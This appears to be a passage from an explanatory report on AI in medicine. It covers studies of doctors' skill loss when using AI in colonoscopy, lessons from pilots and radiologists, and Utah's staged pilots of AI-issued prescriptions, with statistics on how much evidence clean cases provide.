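A Norwegian trial showed no lasting drop in how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

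| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Parts of the trial were small, with three of the less experienced doctors doing 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. But it was large enough to make a lasting fall as big as the one in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, unlikely. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

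Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect might wear off once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. From 2021 to 2023, half of the examination rooms at a hospital in Yokohama had AI, and doctors alternated between working with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a loss. The two groups of patients may also have differed. *Reply to Henry and East* reports that doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8 per cent of the patients examined without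 AI and 0.7 per cent of the others, and attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences.

Together, the three studies do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish result gives clinics that introduce AI a reason to measure how well their doctors perform without it, but it is too weak to justify keeping AI out.

### Pilots' manual flying

Airlines have had automation for much longer, and the evidence from pilots, reviewed in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), supports the concern about practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. If the same is true of colonoscopy, 28 years' experience protects a doctor less than one might expect. Simulator research by Casner and colleagues found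 that pilots who rely on automation keep their aircraft-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Looking for adenomas depends heavily on attention and judgement, so it may be closer to the thinking skills that faded.

Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, which weakens this evidence. The FAA, the American regulator, still thought it strong enough to act on. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it had no way to tell whether anyone was following its recommendation.

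### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly without AI. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling this work, in the clinic or in simulation, and auditing doctors' results with and without AI separately. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov want sessions without AI for trainees in particular. Some professions already require a minimum amount of recent work. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and British controllers must work a set number of hours each month. Reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they can resume.

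| Remedy | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Detection fell in Poland and held up in Yokohama, though doctors in both places often worked without AI | How much unaided work is enough |
| Simulator practice | Teaches some medical skills better than traditional clinical training | Whether it preserves skill in doctors who use AI every day |
| Tests of unaided skill | Reactor operators take an annual operating test | Whether testing doctors leads to fewer missed cancers |
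| Prompts to think before accepting advice | Promising in behavioural experiments | Whether patients benefit |

The Polish study casts doubt on the value of AI-off days, because its doctors already had them. Nearly half of the colonoscopies included after AI was installed were done without it, and detection fell in those. Unaided work may need feedback to be useful. A doctor who misses an adenoma on an AI-off day usually never finds out, and so practises looking without being corrected.

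A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to use AI always, half the time or never, and then testing all of them without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group if every result were independent. They would need more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

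Radiologists could also form their own opinion before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 cases unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps that showed what had influenced it. The researchers had secretly altered 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. They propose that radiologists write down their impression of each case before seeing the AI's rating, and that training cover common AI failures. Written first impressions would also show how often radiologists change their minds after seeing the AI's rating, and whether they were right to. But writing them takes time, and saving time is one reason to buy the software. Training may not be enough by itself, since a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias.

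### Whether lost skill matters if the machine is always there

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to speak of "skill reallocation", and they draw a comparison with calculators, which have made people slower at long division, though few mind. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame of video can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Screening can also usually wait, so a clinic can rebook its patients if the software fails, whereas an air traffic controller has to deal with the aircraft already in the sector.

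Gan and Gan give the argument some mathematical support but also show a drawback. In their model, an organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors. With a modest automatic checker, staff and software together catch 86.8 per cent of errors, and staff catch 75 per cent when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation no longer finds practice worth paying for. Staff and software then catch 99.3 per cent of errors together, and staff catch 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. On these figures, the organisation still catches more errors overall with the excellent checker unless that checker is out of action more than about 19 per cent of the time.

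However, an average can hide a disaster, since hundreds of hospitals that use the same software may all lose it on the same day. Retraining also takes time. The model does not specify the length of a period, but if it is one month, staff who lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and whose new training needs four months to take effect need to start with 37 per cent more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

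The calculator comparison also holds only if the machine is right whenever it is on. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but screening software misses cancers while running normally, without any warning. When it did, the British readers' sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Bainbridge's operators had to take over from a machine that had stopped, whereas a radiologist has to disagree with one that seems to be working. A screening programme that can postpone appointments can tolerate its staff becoming slower at reading without AI, but it needs them to remain able to see what the software has missed. Colonoscopy depends on that ability even more, because the AI can only mark what the doctor has brought into view.

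A programme like Sweden's could check this with few extra readings. If second radiologists read a random 5 per cent of the low-scoring mammograms without seeing the score, they would add about 44 readings per 1,000 women, and the saving in readings would fall only from 44 to 42 per cent. But cancers are rare in that group. In the earlier example, with one cancer among 880 low-scoring women, the sample would contain one cancer for every 20,000 women screened. A programme would also need to test its radiologists on known cases, as the British researchers did, to learn within a year whether they can still find what the AI misses.

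## AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has approved pilot programmes in which an AI will eventually issue prescriptions that no doctor has checked, whereas radiologists in the Swedish trial still read every mammogram. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medications. Another company, Nolla Health, received permission in October 2026 for its AI to write new prescriptions for acne.

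### What the two systems may prescribe

Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It refers complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal.

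Nolla's AI also makes a diagnosis. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The drugs are topical and include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

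### Who permits it and who is liable

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it temporarily suspend state rules to study AI products in use, provided the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, including those against practising without a licence, for 12 months as long as the company followed the agreed procedures.

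Patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and that companies must self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that covers AI. It also says that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic contract, in which the division agrees not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors who only lend their names to the AI's renewals, though a patient could sue them.

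Doctronic had tried to limit its liability further. Its terms of service told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and the state now prohibits companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

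Utah can't waive federal law, and the FDA reviews many kinds of medical software before sale, as it did with the sepsis monitor from Johns Hopkins. Federal law exempts some software that only advises a professional who can independently review the reasons for its advice, but an AI that sends out a prescription before any doctor has seen it would be hard to fit into that exemption. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it doesn't mean the FDA has found the software safe.

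Regulation is difficult partly because the FDA regulates products while states license the people who prescribe, and this software is a product that does a prescriber's work. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. One idea is to make some of them demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Utah is considering having the FDA evaluate an AI's training and the state then monitor the AI through a "digital residency", according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. A competence test would have the same gap as the trainee controllers' examination, because it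 would assess the AI without the doctors who supervise it.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

Nolla and Doctronic both start with a doctor approving every prescription, and both plan to end with a doctor checking a sample. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages for Nolla. Doctronic's contract sets out its stages.

| Oversight | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
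|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | Monthly, 5 to 10 per cent |

The state has since tightened the requirements for Doctronic's first stage. Originally, 250 patients were enough to complete the stage for the whole list of drugs, little more than one per drug on average. Now the company needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the state has to approve the move.

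The state also describes the acne stages differently from the press. According to its FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after "hundreds of cases" in which doctors agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI never overlooks a rule that should have stopped it. Later reviews are weekly, then monthly, with a sample of at least 10 per cent. A condition based on performance is safer than a count of patients, because a company that does badly can't advance just by treating more people.

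### Doctronic's first results

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from the stage in which a doctor must approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, for every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information on the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed those and approved most, leaving about two that neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. Doctors considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious.

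The first doctor's 91 per cent agreement on renewals is a fairer measure than the 97 per cent that supporters quote, which includes a second doctor's reviews. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had hesitated over, so those reviews could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The state told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and rated the risk in the disagreements as generally mild. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said officials knew of no serious safety incidents after about three months. These findings are encouraging for ordinary requests, but a serious error that happens once in 1,000 renewals could easily be missing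 from a small sample.

### What a run of clean cases can show

The 3/*n* rule for controllers learning about a rare fault in their tools applies here too. After *n* cases without a serious error, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | When a company reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's first stage |
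| 250 | 1.2% | End of Doctronic's first stage |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's second stage |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Doctronic's second stage |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | After eight years at 100 patients a day |

The last row assumes that a doctor checks every case. If doctors checked only 10 per cent of cases, the AI would have to issue three million prescriptions to provide the same evidence. Any errors raise the limit, and one error in 500 cases would raise it from 0.6 per cent to about 0.95 per cent. The state's 95 per cent agreement rule allows five disagreements in 100 cases, but with that result the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent.

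These limits hold only if later patients resemble the earlier ones. In a hypothetical example, the AI makes serious errors in 20 per cent of patients with a skin condition that looks like acne. If five of the first 500 patients have the condition, there is a one in three chance that the AI treats all five correctly and completes the first 500 without a serious error. If the company then advertises more widely and 10 per cent of its new patients have the condition, the overall error rate will be 2 per cent, more than three times the limit the regulator calculated. The Utah office acknowledges that people who choose to use Doctronic may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

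A change to the software can have the same effect. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals had been overcautious. If the system also approved the nine in every 100 requests that it had referred overcautiously, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it had previously left to doctors. Its earlier clean approvals would be little evidence that it was right to approve these.

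The estimated error rate also depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If they catch half, 500 cases with no detected errors support an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the error rate, instead of 0.6. They may catch far fewer errors of some kinds, because they judge a renewal on information that the AI collected. For example, a patient on blood pressure tablets might forget to mention taking ibuprofen every day, when the combination is damaging their kidneys. The AI and a doctor who reads the same answers could both approve the renewal, because neither has a recent blood test that might have revealed the problem.

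### Why weak evidence may be enough for acne

The limit of 0.6 per cent would allow six serious mistakes in every 1,000 acne patients. With this list of drugs, even a serious mistake would usually mean irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve, and the patient could stop the treatment. A daily review could correct a wrong prescription the next day. The worst mistakes would probably be treating another condition as acne and delaying the correct diagnosis. The fixed rules reduce other risks, though a rule against treating pregnant patients works only if they know they are pregnant and report it. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve everything.

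The Utah office openly applies this reasoning and is less willing to test an AI on a task when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that standard, Doctronic's list is harder to defend than Nolla's. It includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and a patient who wrongly goes without it could have a stroke. In May the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill of such drugs, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and up-to-date laboratory results.

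The same stages would be unacceptable for an agent that separates aircraft. If it issued 1,000 clearances a day in one sector (an invented figure), an error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean six unsafe clearances a day. Even at one in 100,000, the 32 sectors of London Area Control would together have an unsafe clearance about every three days. Most would not cause a collision, because pilots, controllers and TCAS provide further protection. For any that did, a review the next day would be too late. Introducing software in stages is easier in air traffic planning, where people have hours to change a bad plan. A developer could collect 300,000 safe clearances in a simulator, but this evidence would have the same limits as the simulated tests of TCAS.

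### The dispute over access and safety

The state and the companies argue that the current system also harms patients. The office cites an estimate that about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Quicker renewals would prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

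Officials also argue that a limited pilot is the best way to learn whether the rules should change. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replied that the state had started the pilot without consulting it. In April the board called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that without one patients could stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years.

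In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to stop the pilot, pointing out that medical professionals had vetted it and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. These are good reasons not to stop the first stage, but they don't answer the objection to the later ones. The board's complaint about consultation was also justified. Clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before the launch, but members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about several drugs on it, and the state then removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. Officials now discuss new proposals with a working group from the medical board.

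Critics also object that the AI can renew drugs without seeing the patient's full medical record. The office replies that many doctors and pharmacists do the same. For example, pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that records matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic treats. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it, partly because the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weak, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office says recent kidney tests are relevant.

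The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes letting the AI renew prescriptions by itself until independent evidence shows it is safe and effective. It argues that the AI's agreement with doctors is not enough, since reviewers may trust the software too much, and that responsibility for harm is unresolved. Other medical groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how their devices perform (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Utah's insurance rule helps injured patients collect damages, but it leaves courts to divide the blame between the company and a doctor who may never have seen the prescription.

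Agreement rates also can't show whether patients benefit, and the office's status report said it did not yet have robust evidence that they do. The office could test this by offering AI renewals to a random half of eligible patients and comparing how many in each half run out of their medicine. It would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share who run out. The trial would be far too small to rule out rare harm, but it would show whether there is a benefit to weigh against that risk.
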